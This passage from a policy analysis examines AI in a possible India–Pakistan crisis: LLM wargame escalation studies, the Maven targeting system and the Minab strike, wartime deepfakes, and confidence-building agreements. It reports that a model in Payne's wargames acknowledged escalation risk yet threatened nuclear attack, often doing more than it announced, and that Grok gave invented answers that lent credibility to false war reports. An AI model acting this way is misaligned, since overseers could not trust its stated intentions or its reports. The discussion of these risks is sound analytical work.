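| Told to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The score fell by only about 8 percent when the researchers gave the model a short summary of research on escalation but did not ask it to reflect on the summary. When they told the model to think about de-escalation, it took no nuclear actions, although it still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national-security work are premature, because users can reduce the risk so easily.

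That conclusion goes further than the evidence from one small model in one game. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model could have scored well by doing very little. A lower temperature mainly makes answers more predictable, so if a dangerous recommendation was already the model's most likely answer, the model could give it more often.

Asking a model to reflect doesn't guarantee restraint either. Payne made his models reflect before every move. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. The topic of reflection may matter more, since Elbaum and Panter got their largest reduction by asking specifically about de-escalation.

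For a staff officer, this means a short instruction can change the advice a great deal. If fewer than 50 words about de-escalation can more than halve the score, an instruction to strike last might raise it. None of the three studies tested an aim like India's, but doing so would be simple and useful.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The best-known wartime example of AI in targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. In the Iran war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on enemy positions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

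That comparison does not isolate the effect of the software, because the pace also depended on having enough aircraft, missiles and targets already selected. Teams work in parallel and can check targets before a war, so the average of one target every 86 seconds, at a thousand a day, is not the time anyone spent on each. The pace later fell to 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

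On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed scores of children. According to Just Security, the school was on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible, and people familiar with the investigation blamed old targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

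Whether AI contributed is disputed. Critics said that relying too heavily on AI had led to targeting errors and needless civilian deaths in Iran. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at the school. They said the language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. According to Military Times, former military officials blamed the people who had selected outdated data and fed it into Maven.

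A later report complicates that explanation. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained the alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that calls for Washington to publish its findings were growing in July.

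If CNN's sources are right, the platform helped by flagging the old data. People may still have ignored the alerts because the system let them plan strikes faster than they could check them. The error would then be human, but the technology would have contributed to it by speeding up planning. Without the full investigation, nobody outside the US government can tell how much it contributed.

An AI planning tool that relies on outdated data could contribute to escalation between India and Pakistan. Suppose Pakistan moved nuclear warheads into a depot that India's database still listed as an ordinary ammunition store. The tool could recommend the depot as a limited conventional target, and an Indian commander could approve the strike without knowing the warheads were there. Pakistan might see the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

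### Where planning tools could help

Better software could have given commanders more choices in 2025. For example, adding Bahawalpur as a target forced India to send its air force. A planning tool might have found another way to reach the target, or warned that India could lose aircraft if it attacked without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences. When Chauhan asked for two more targets on 10 May, the tool could have listed ways to pause. Payne's results suggest that planners should require every list to include at least one option that ends the fighting, rather than rely on the model to recommend one.

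Some checks on red lines do not need a language model. India sent loitering munitions to search for radars around Sargodha, about ten kilometres from the Kirana Hills, a site associated with nuclear weapons. A simple program could flag any search area within, say, 15 kilometres of such a site and require a senior officer to approve it. The program can run in a fraction of a second, and an engineer can check why it raised an alarm. However, it can protect only the sites on its list, and the officer still has to take the alarm seriously.

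The most valuable use of AI planning tools may be to rehearse the other side's view. Elbaum and Panter point out that planners could run far more simulations with software than with human players. In the Stimson Center's 2019 exercise, the Indian team considered its offensive limited, while the Pakistani team expected to use a nuclear weapon. Indian planners could use a model given Pakistani doctrine and statements to see that disagreement before they chose their targets, and Pakistani planners could do the same with a model of Indian views.

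The rehearsal would be only as good as the model's assessment of the opponent. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 detected that Claude often did more than it had announced, but wrongly attributed this consistent pattern to poor self-control. Official histories could also mislead a model. The Caravan argues that Chauhan's account presents operational missteps as controlled successes, so a tool trained on it would underestimate how easily a limited strike can go wrong.

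Planners can guard against this by changing the assumptions between runs and looking for options that work in most runs. They could also give each side its stated aim, so that India would insist on striking last and Pakistan on responding to each strike with greater force. Running the simulation until one side abandoned its aim would show both militaries the flaw in their plans while they could still change them.

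## What do fabricated images and video do in a fast crisis?

On 8 May 2025, the second day of fighting, a fake video appeared online of Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* showed that someone had added a voice, almost certainly computer-generated, to footage of a press conference from December 2024. The Indian channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video, and three Indian newspapers reported the supposed admission online. All four later removed or rewrote their reports. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* exposed the fake in Pakistan the day it appeared, and Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, did so in India at 1.15 pm the next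 day.

A deepfake is video or audio made with AI in which a real person appears to say or do something they didn't. In May 2025, deepfakes circulated alongside old film, video-game footage and invented news reports, most of which needed no AI.

### The main fabrications

*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the British research group ISD, measured how far false claims spread on the social network X and how long corrections took. Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), a study for a US think tank. The table combines findings from both studies and from Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation. Each view count is for one post, so the total reach was larger. Community Notes are short corrections that X's users write and X displays under a post.

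| Fabrication | Type | Date | Views | Correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | AI video | 1 May | 793,300 | Community Note within 24 hours | ISD |
| Wreck of an Indian MiG-29, described as a Rafale | Photo from 2024 | 6 May, UK time | 611,300 | Note within 10 minutes, gone by 27 May | ISD |
| Chaudhry admits losing two jets | Old video, AI voice | 8 May | 824,800 | Press correction the same day; no Note | ISD |
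| Karachi port "in ashes" | False report | 8 May | 2 million | No Note | ISD |
| Military montage from a Pakistani government account | Includes video-game footage | 8 May | 2.4 million | Note after more than 20 hours | ISD |
| Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins | AI image | During the conflict | 9.6 million | No Note by mid-May | Khan, Raj and Khan |
| Pakistani bulletin confirming a radiation leak | Forged document, probably AI-made | 13 May | 453,800 | Official denial on 14 May | Soch Fact Check |

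Other deepfakes showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat, and Modi and two of his ministers apologising to Pakistan.

### False reports of captured cities

The false story of an Indian attack on Karachi's port began at about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, when a Hindu nationalist account on X wrote that the whole port was in ashes. Other accounts added images, including footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack, according to ISD. On 9 May the port's X account announced "heavy damage", but the port blamed hackers for the post. Some newspapers had already printed the story, and one television anchor apologised only after nearly 12 hours, SAAG reports. The Indian navy eventually said it had been on high alert but had not attacked, according to Countercurrents' *How disinformation surge during India Pakistan conflict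 alarmed the narrative* (2025).

On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Other channels said India had invaded Islamabad or bombed Lahore, according to Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Several also reported that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest after a coup. The Washington Post said an Indian journalist had received the coup story in a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, India's public broadcaster. Prasar Bharati investigated and denied sending it, according to Storyboard18's *Prasar Bharati rebuts Washington Post's false coup claim, demands apology*.

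Pakistani media also spread false stories. The state news agency reported that Pakistani jets had destroyed an Indian S-400 air defence system and that Indian missiles had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). Many Pakistani accounts used AI images to support a false claim that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh.

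Some people spread false reports knowingly. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers that advised, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it". According to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026), an unnamed Indian security official told The Washington Post that misinformation had been a deliberate tactic but had backfired and embarrassed India. *Missiles, Misinformation, and Minds*, an Indian essay from the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, argues that all modern states fight this way and that foreign coverage was lopsided.

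### The radiation rumour

The radiation rumour spread after the ceasefire. India had announced strikes on the Sargodha air base, close to the Kirana Hills, and people speculated that India had also hit nuclear material in the hills. On 12 May Air Marshal A.K. Bharti denied hitting them. Around midnight that night, several large Indian accounts posted almost identical claims of a medical emergency in Pakistan, illustrated with hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic.

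A forged government bulletin followed on 13 May. It was attributed to a nonexistent "National Radiological Safety Division" and gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours". The star in its copy of Pakistan's state emblem had eight points instead of five. It attributed the leak to an "Indium 192" source. In Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*, a scientist says the writer must have confused this with iridium-192, which is used in medicine and engineering. Proofreading could have removed most of these mistakes.

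That day a reporter asked the US State Department whether it had sent a team to Pakistan because of the leak. Its spokesman neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying he had "nothing to preview". Pakistan's climate ministry disowned the bulletin on 14 May, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral claims of radiation leak in Pakistan are false* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025), dated 15 May. This was the clearest denial from a body outside the conflict, and it came about two days after the forgery. By comparison, India had gone from its first strikes to its attack on the air bases in three days during the fighting.

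### Was AI the main source?

Old footage was much more common than AI-made material. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict. According to BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025), 65 of the 101 concerned old or unrelated material and 13 concerned AI. Even if all 13 were about the conflict, they would make up less than a fifth of the 69. Khan, Raj and Khan also found that recycled images were the most common technique in both countries. *The narrative war*, in Pakistan's The News, mentions only "a handful" of AI videos.

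These counts measure how many claims fact-checkers examined, not how many people saw them. The AI-made stadium image had more views than any other post in the table. A false television report can reach millions but produce only one fact-check. The political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan, quoted in Countercurrents, noted that misinformation had also spread in 2019, but that in 2025 major, credible news outlets ran fabricated stories.

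*Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives AI a larger role. But the roughly 1,100 posts it examines, collected until December 2025, include hate speech and sexualised fake images of Indian servicewomen as well as false war reports. AI may have been more important for humiliating the enemy than for fabricating reports of battles.

### Did public anger push leaders to escalate?

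A false report of a massacre or a humiliating defeat could make voters demand retaliation and make a ceasefire look like surrender. *Misinformation campaign brought India and Pakistan closer to war* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media and politics, as saying that the misinformation of May 2025 "had the power to push two nuclear armed countries closer to war". Khan, Raj and Khan conclude that it pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions. Neither Pal nor their report identifies a decision that the misinformation changed. Khan, Khan and colleagues say they did not try to measure its effect on public opinion.

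Most of this material appeared too late to have caused India's first strikes. The surge of false claims began on 7 May, after the missiles had landed. By Anil Chauhan's account, which The Caravan summarises, Modi, his defence minister and the military chiefs had chosen the targets before the strikes. Both governments stopped fighting on 10 May, the day after Indian viewers heard false reports that their army was in Pakistan, though these reports may have made that decision harder.

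Fabricated images of victory can also reduce the pressure to escalate. BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, told the Reuters Institute that official pictures of the first strikes had satisfied Indian audiences, who at first felt little need to invent more. Fabricated pictures of a success might also satisfy people at home, while angering people across the border.

Pakistan's denial of its probable drone attacks made India's reply look unprovoked to many Pakistanis. The denial needed no AI, yet it is the falsehood with the best-documented effect on public pressure.

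### Could false reports reach military software?

Open-source intelligence is information from public material, such as social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. A data-fusion program that used it could mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose that on a given night there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack on Karachi port, and that a report of an attack is three times as likely to appear if the attack is real. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

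**odds after n reports = odds before × 3ⁿ**

One report raises the chance of a real attack to only 0.3 percent, but ten independent reports raise it to 98 percent. If ten television channels have all copied the same post, they should count as one report, and the chance is still 0.3 percent. To detect the copying, software would have to trace each story to its origin, but the hacked port account would have looked like a separate, official source.

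There is no public evidence that this happened inside either military. India's Sanjay system combines reports from battlefield sensors, and neither country has said that its targeting software reads social media. The problem did occur in a civilian program, X's AI chatbot Grok. The fact-checker Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that many users asked Grok whether the reports about Karachi were true, and that it often gave invented or outdated answers that made the reports more believable. A military language model that summarised public reports could make the same mistake.

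Fake evidence of damage could also mislead the attacker. One popular video supposedly showed the damage at Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. BOOM identified the place as Khartoum airport in Sudan, partly because a wrecked plane had "Sudan" written on its tail. An Indian analyst who believed the clip would have overestimated what India's missiles had done.

Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* describes more dangerous fakes, including AI-made satellite images and a recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. It gives no source for either, and neither appears in the reports by BOOM, by ISD, or by Khan, Raj and Khan.

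### When people stop believing true reports

Fabrications can also make accurate reports look false. On 9 May Firstpost's *Debunking Pakistan’s 21 big lies about India and Operation Sindoor* (2025) rejected a report that three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir, although local officials had told Reuters of three crashes there. According to The Wire's *Three things the CDS interviews in Singapore tell us*, Chauhan confirmed on 31 May that India had lost jets on the first night but would not say how many.

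Pakistani accounts had illustrated India's aircraft losses with photographs of Indian jets that crashed in 2021 and 2024, which made the real losses easier to dismiss. Fact-checkers rightly rejected the pictures, but a reader could easily take that to mean India had lost no aircraft. The Indian government added to the confusion by blocking The Wire's website for about 24 hours, until the outlet removed an article reporting Pakistan's claim to have shot down a Rafale.

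The radiation rumour had a similar effect. The bulletin was a forgery, but in August 2026 Chauhan said that a stray Indian munition may have hit the Kirana Hills, The Week reported. Soch Fact Check had been careful to say in 2025 that it was judging the document, not whether India had struck a nuclear site.

No known military decision depended on these doubts, since India's leaders knew what had happened to their own aircraft. The danger would be greater after an accident. If India fired another missile by mistake, it would need Pakistan to believe its explanation within minutes, and Pakistani officers would have good reason to distrust a video of an Indian general apologising.

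### What leaders could check for themselves

The strongest reason to doubt that fabrications affected decisions is that leaders have better sources of information. Pakistan's government could telephone Karachi port, and India's government knew where its own troops were. American officials spoke directly to both governments, and the two armies used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire. Most of the fabrications of May 2025 concerned events that at least one government could check this way. A forged order to prepare nuclear weapons would be harder to dismiss, because the other side could not inspect the weapons.

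Senior officials sometimes believe what they see online. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted Britain's Daily Telegraph as calling Pakistan's air force "the undisputed king of the skies". Das (2025), in *Pakistan's Deputy PM Quotes Fake Article To Hail PAF*, found that the front page was AI-made and full of spelling mistakes and gibberish. The Pakistani broadcaster Geo News confirmed the error in *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. An Indian minister, Kiren Rijiju, had shared the false Karachi story with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill. Dar was boasting rather than choosing a military response, but he had been among the officials who spoke to Rubio on 10 May.

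Chauhan said the armed forces had also used about 15 percent of their time to counter false narratives, according to The Wire's *Armed forces diverting resources to fight misinformation is a matter of concern*. This is presumably a rough estimate, but it is the clearest official evidence that fabrications affected military work.

### What detection and denials achieved

Detection tools helped to expose the Chaudhry video, but their results differed, and finding the original press conference was more conclusive. One tool rated the audio 99 percent likely to be AI-generated and the pictures only 3 percent, because the pictures were mostly real. In NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?*, five of seven audio tests gave a high score for synthetic speech. An editor who checked only the pictures, or used one of the other two audio tests, might have passed the clip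 as genuine.

AI-detection tools don't help with the most common kind of fake, which is real footage presented as showing a different event. Film of an air strike on Gaza will pass a test for AI, so a fact-checker has to find out where and when it was filmed.

X's own corrections were unreliable. It labelled every copy of the Trump deepfake that ISD found as manipulated media, but the most popular copies of the Chaudhry video had no correction. ISD suggests that Trump's greater fame made his video easier to identify as a fake. Of the 437 X posts that Khan, Raj and Khan examined, only 73 (17 percent) had a Community Note.

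Official denials were sometimes quick, but broadcasters could ignore them. The Network of Women in Media said, in a statement quoted by the Reuters Institute, that several Indian outlets had disregarded their own government's corrections. Denials are also less credible when governments spread false material themselves, as Pakistan's did with its video-game clip.

Many of the fabrications are still available. By August 2026 TikTok had removed most of the posts that Khan, Khan and colleagues had recorded there, but all the X posts they had recorded from April and May 2025 were still online. Users can recycle them in the next crisis, as they recycled footage from Gaza in the 2025 crisis.

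## Which agreements and safeguards could slow a crisis down?

A government can check a suspicious video or an unexplained explosion most quickly by asking the other side, and India and Pakistan have been able to do so for decades. They have a military hotline and several agreements meant to keep accidents and misunderstandings from leading to war. The latest of the nuclear agreements dates from 2007, before either country had many armed drones, and none of them mentions AI.

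### How the existing arrangements performed

| Arrangement | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DGMO hotline | A direct line between the two armies' operations chiefs | Depends on political leaders wanting to talk |
| 1988 non-attack agreement | A ban on attacking declared nuclear installations | Leaves out air bases near nuclear weapons |
| 2005 missile-test agreement | Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | Leaves out cruise missiles and drones |
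| 2007 nuclear-accident agreement | Immediate notice of serious accidents with nuclear weapons | Leaves out accidents with conventional weapons |

In several crises before 2025, India and Pakistan did not use the hotline, partly because each feared the other would use it to deceive. McClafferty's interviewees said that both armies kept using it throughout the May 2025 conflict. India used it to report its first strikes, and the two operations chiefs later arranged the ceasefire on it. But neither officer can stop a war on his own authority. McClafferty cites 13 of her 30 interviews to support the point that the hotline works only when political leaders are ready to de-escalate. On 10 May, Pakistan's operations chief first tried to call at 9.15 am, but the two officers did not agree on a ceasefire until about 3.30 pm. Better equipment would not have shortened that wait if India still had strikes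 to carry out.

Under the 1988 agreement, the two governments exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January. They did so even in 2002, when their armies were mobilised on the border. Some of McClafferty's interviewees said the agreement also held in May 2025. India had other reasons to avoid nuclear sites, including radioactive fallout and the risk of a nuclear response, so McClafferty gives the agreement too much credit when she concludes that it prevented strikes on them. The agreement left India free to strike Nur Khan, an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. Outsiders cannot tell whether it covers the Kirana Hills, where a stray Indian munition may have landed, because the lists are secret.

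India and Pakistan first promised each other notice of ballistic missile tests at the Lahore summit in February 1999, and signed a formal agreement in October 2005. Each country must give at least three days' notice, launch from at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control, and aim at an area at least 75 kilometres from both. A radar crew that knows about a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But a government can still use a test as a threat, as Pakistan probably did when it launched three missiles in four days in May 2002. Advance notice could draw more attention to the threat.

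The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons that could spread harmful radioactivity to both countries or create a risk of nuclear war. Neither country has reported such an accident, so the agreement is untested. India's accidental BrahMos launch in 2022 came closest, but India could argue that the agreement did not apply to a conventional missile. The 1991 agreement on airspace violations did apply, yet India said nothing in public for two days. Another written duty to report accidents would not solve this problem, because a government that has just made a dangerous mistake may still want to find out what happened, and how much blame it faces, before it calls anyone.

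### Can outside mediators keep up?

| Crisis | Main American step | Result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Early June: Clinton makes withdrawal his condition for helping | 4 July: Sharif agrees | About a month |
| 2002 | June: Armitage takes Musharraf's promise to Delhi | Tension falls that month; India announces its withdrawal in October | About four months to the withdrawal |
| 2019 | Night of 27–28 February: Bolton and Pompeo call both governments | Afternoon of 28 February: Khan announces the pilot's release | Less than a day |
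| 2025 | 9 May, 9.30 pm Indian time: Vance calls Modi | 10 May, 5 pm: ceasefire | 19½ hours |

American diplomacy has become much faster, but so has the fighting. In the 19½ hours after Vance's call, India attacked at least 11 Pakistani military sites and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at India.

The quick ceasefire is also weak evidence that Washington could stop a government that wanted to continue. Daniel Markey, a South Asia specialist at the Stimson Center, told South Asian Voices (2025) that the United States had played an important part without using threats or incentives. India had gone beyond its original aims, Pakistan was uncomfortable with how far the fighting had gone, and both had their own reasons to stop. He said no outside power could offer the two countries enough to prevent a nuclear war if they wanted to fight one.

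Markey's main criticism is that in both 2019 and 2025, Washington first concentrated on supporting India, and its mixed messages before India's first strikes amounted to a kind of green light for an attack. He argues that it pressed hard for restraint only when it feared nuclear escalation. This criticism is more useful than Saima Afzal's argument in Foreign Policy In Focus that the United States lacks ways of managing crises that move at machine speed, because India waited about two weeks before striking in both crises, which left plenty of time for diplomacy.

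However, earlier pressure could encourage India to strike sooner. India's army designed its Cold Start plan partly to act before foreign governments could intervene. If the United States became better at restraining India in the first two weeks of a crisis, some Indian planners would want to strike in the first two days, and AI planning software would make that easier.

Relying on mediators can also encourage risky behaviour. India and Pakistan compete for outside support by making war look likely while also showing restraint, a pattern Moeed Yusuf calls "brokered bargaining", according to a collection of expert views from South Asian Voices. This works only if outsiders are watching and care. In the same collection, Tanvi Kulkarni of APLN argues that signals to outsiders will matter less as outsiders become less able and willing to intervene.

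American relations with both countries have changed since the conflict. McClafferty found that Pakistan, which had come to doubt Washington's impartiality after 2019, trusted it again as a go-between. Many Indian commentators were angry about President Trump's claim to have arranged the ceasefire and his offers to help settle the Kashmir dispute. Trump gave Asim Munir lunch at the White House in June 2025 and raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent in August, though Markey had expected Washington to go back to treating India as its most important partner in the region. A trade deal in February 2026 reduced the tariffs.

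In another crisis, Pakistan may be readier than in 2019 to believe an American assurance, and India may be more reluctant to be seen accepting one. The two countries could get around this as they did in May 2025, when Pakistan offered a ceasefire over the military hotline, which allowed India to deny that anyone had mediated.

China would find it harder to mediate because it is Pakistan's partner and arms supplier and India's rival. Andrew Small of the German Marshall Fund told South Asian Voices that China could have intervened forcefully after India's strikes in 2025, but did little more than call for restraint and give Pakistan some protection at the United Nations. McClafferty lists Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain among the other countries that urged restraint. Any of them could carry messages. Markey thinks the United States has another advantage because it can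 see and hear what is happening on the ground, so it can tell each side whether the other is keeping to a ceasefire. AI could help American analysts do this within minutes, but India and Pakistan would still have to believe them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The simplest proposal about AI is a promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It passed on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. India, Pakistan and China all abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the countries that voted against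 it.

These votes are a poor guide to what the governments think about human control. Britain, France and the United States voted no although they had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both explained their votes, according to the voting record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Neither appears to want machines to make nuclear decisions. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) says that India, in its 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, kept human judgement at the centre of nuclear decisions. In an older statement, Pakistan asked whether humans would continue to hold the "off switch" as AI reached the battlefield (Pakistan Mission to the UN in Geneva, *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*).

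Nuclear-armed states may also have disliked the resolution's opening, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of deterrence. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

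The resolution would have had little practical effect even if India and Pakistan had supported it. Mexico stressed when introducing the text that it proposed no new mechanism or process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what ensuring human control involves for nuclear weapons in particular. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

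A broader UN resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Neither India nor Pakistan opposed it or abstained. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States voted against the resolution, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). It said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States is therefore unlikely to press India and Pakistan to accept AI rules through the UN, but it could still encourage them to agree on rules between themselves.

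India has been more cautious than Pakistan at international summits on responsible military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including Pakistan but not India or China, endorsed a non-binding document that included human control over nuclear decisions. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

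In her commentary for APLN, Sahar Khan suggests that India and Pakistan each publicly pledge never to give an autonomous system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such a pledge would not have changed any past crisis, because people made all the known decisions. It would also be almost impossible to verify, since neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command software. Nor would it cover a leader who ordered a launch because of a false warning from a machine.

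A more useful pledge would specify what the human must be able to do. For example, it could require officers to confirm any warning of a nuclear attack with a second sensor that does not depend on the same software. Inspectors still could not check this, but each military could build the standard into its own procedures. India need not worry that a pledge to Pakistan would leave it at a disadvantage against China, because the Chinese and American presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

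### Notices and calls about missiles and drones

Extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles would close an obvious gap. Pakistan has proposed this, but India has not accepted it. Advocates usually cite the BrahMos accident, but the extension would not have prevented it, because India was not conducting a test. It might even have increased tension that evening. Pakistani officers at first assumed that the missile was heading for an Indian firing range, and they would have had less reason to think so if India had been required to announce such tests and had not announced one.

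Advance notice would have helped only if combined with a rule to telephone immediately after a misfire. Officials could prepare a message template beforehand, with spaces for the launch site, the missile's last known direction and whether it carried a warhead, and a statement that no other launches were under way. A duty officer could then fill it in and deliver it within a minute or two, without waiting for ministers to agree on the wording. Pakistan might not believe the message, but it could compare the details with its own radar data.

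Drones are harder to cover because armies fly so many of them. Khan proposes a dedicated channel for the two militaries to quickly clarify what had crossed the border, whose it was, and whether someone had faked a radar track. In peacetime, this could settle an argument over a lost surveillance drone. It would have done little on the night of 7–8 May 2025, when India reported a large drone attack and Pakistan denied making one, because Pakistan could have repeated the denial on the new channel. It also could not have explained the explosion in the Kirana Hills if, as seems likely, India did not know at the time where its munition had landed.

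### Limits on autonomous munitions near nuclear sites

India and Pakistan could agree not to send munitions that choose their own targets within a fixed distance of nuclear sites. A limit of 15 kilometres would have kept India's loitering munitions away from the Kirana Hills. It would also have protected most of the area around the nearby Sargodha air base, including any radars that India wanted to destroy first. India would object, and a large exclusion zone would reward Pakistan for placing conventional forces close to nuclear ones.

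Pakistan would have a different objection. To protect its secret warhead stores, it would have to tell India where they are, which would make them easier to attack if the agreement broke down. The two governments could avoid both problems by limiting the zones to sites already on their nuclear lists and banning only weapons that search for targets without an operator. India could still attack Sargodha with a missile aimed at a particular building, and Pakistan would not have to reveal anything new. The agreement would reduce the risk of one of these weapons hitting a listed site by accident, but it would not reduce the fear of a deliberate attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces.

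Khan suggests a related understanding not to conduct cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. Such operations could corrupt warning data or convince leaders that they were about to lose contact with their forces. Compliance would be even harder to verify, because a victim often cannot tell who broke into a network or why.

Pakistan favours a binding treaty to limit autonomous weapons in general, Khan writes, while India prefers flexible rules that leave its technological options open. Global negotiations will not settle this disagreement soon. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because of opposition from the United States and Russia, the talks did not settle whether the rules would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots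 agree to more talks* (2026)).

India also resists regional arms control. On 2 November 2026 a UN committee voted 180 to 2 for a text proposed by Pakistan and Belarus on regional limits to conventional arms. India and Israel cast the only votes against it, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (Mishra, 2026) reports that India has long argued that arms control is a global issue. China is one likely reason, since a limit agreed only with Pakistan would also restrict the weapons India could use against China. A rule about particular places in India and Pakistan would avoid that difficulty better than a limit on types of weapon.

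### Delays and second checks

Afzal calls for "decision buffers" that would slow leaders down at critical moments, and for a human decision in all high-risk targeting. Khan proposes a more specific safeguard, a second confirmation before automated air defences attack new kinds of target during an ambiguous alert.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and what each mistake would cost. Suppose p is the chance that the attack is real, L is the extra harm from responding late to a real attack, and W is the harm from responding to a false one. If a short wait would reveal the truth, waiting is better when

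**p × L < (1 − p) × W**

In the earlier examples of a warning system, an alert had a 9 percent chance of being real in a quiet period and an 84 percent chance in a crisis. In the quiet period, waiting is better unless a late response would do about ten times as much harm as a mistaken one. In the crisis, waiting is better only if a mistaken response would do at least five times as much harm as a late one.

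How long forces should wait before firing depends on the weapon. Shooting down a cheap drone by mistake does little harm, so an air-defence crew under attack should usually fire quickly. Firing a ballistic missile at another country by mistake could start a war, which justifies a pause even when the alarm is probably real.

A second check before firing could have saved the seven people who died at Budgam in 2019, because one call to the base's air traffic controllers might have been enough to identify the helicopter as Indian. India can require such a check without Pakistan's agreement, and has good reason to do so.

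Delays between strikes are harder to arrange because both sides must cooperate. One possible rule would bar each country from starting a new wave of attacks for two hours after the other's operations chief asks to talk. On 10 May 2025, this would have prevented the Indian strikes that Ladwig dates to about 10 am, less than an hour after Pakistan's first call. But either army could abuse the rule by asking for talks whenever it needed time to move its launchers or repair a runway. The rule would also conflict with India's aim of striking last. The two governments might accept a shorter pause that each side could request only once, though they would have to agree on it before the next crisis.

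### Joint exercises on AI failures

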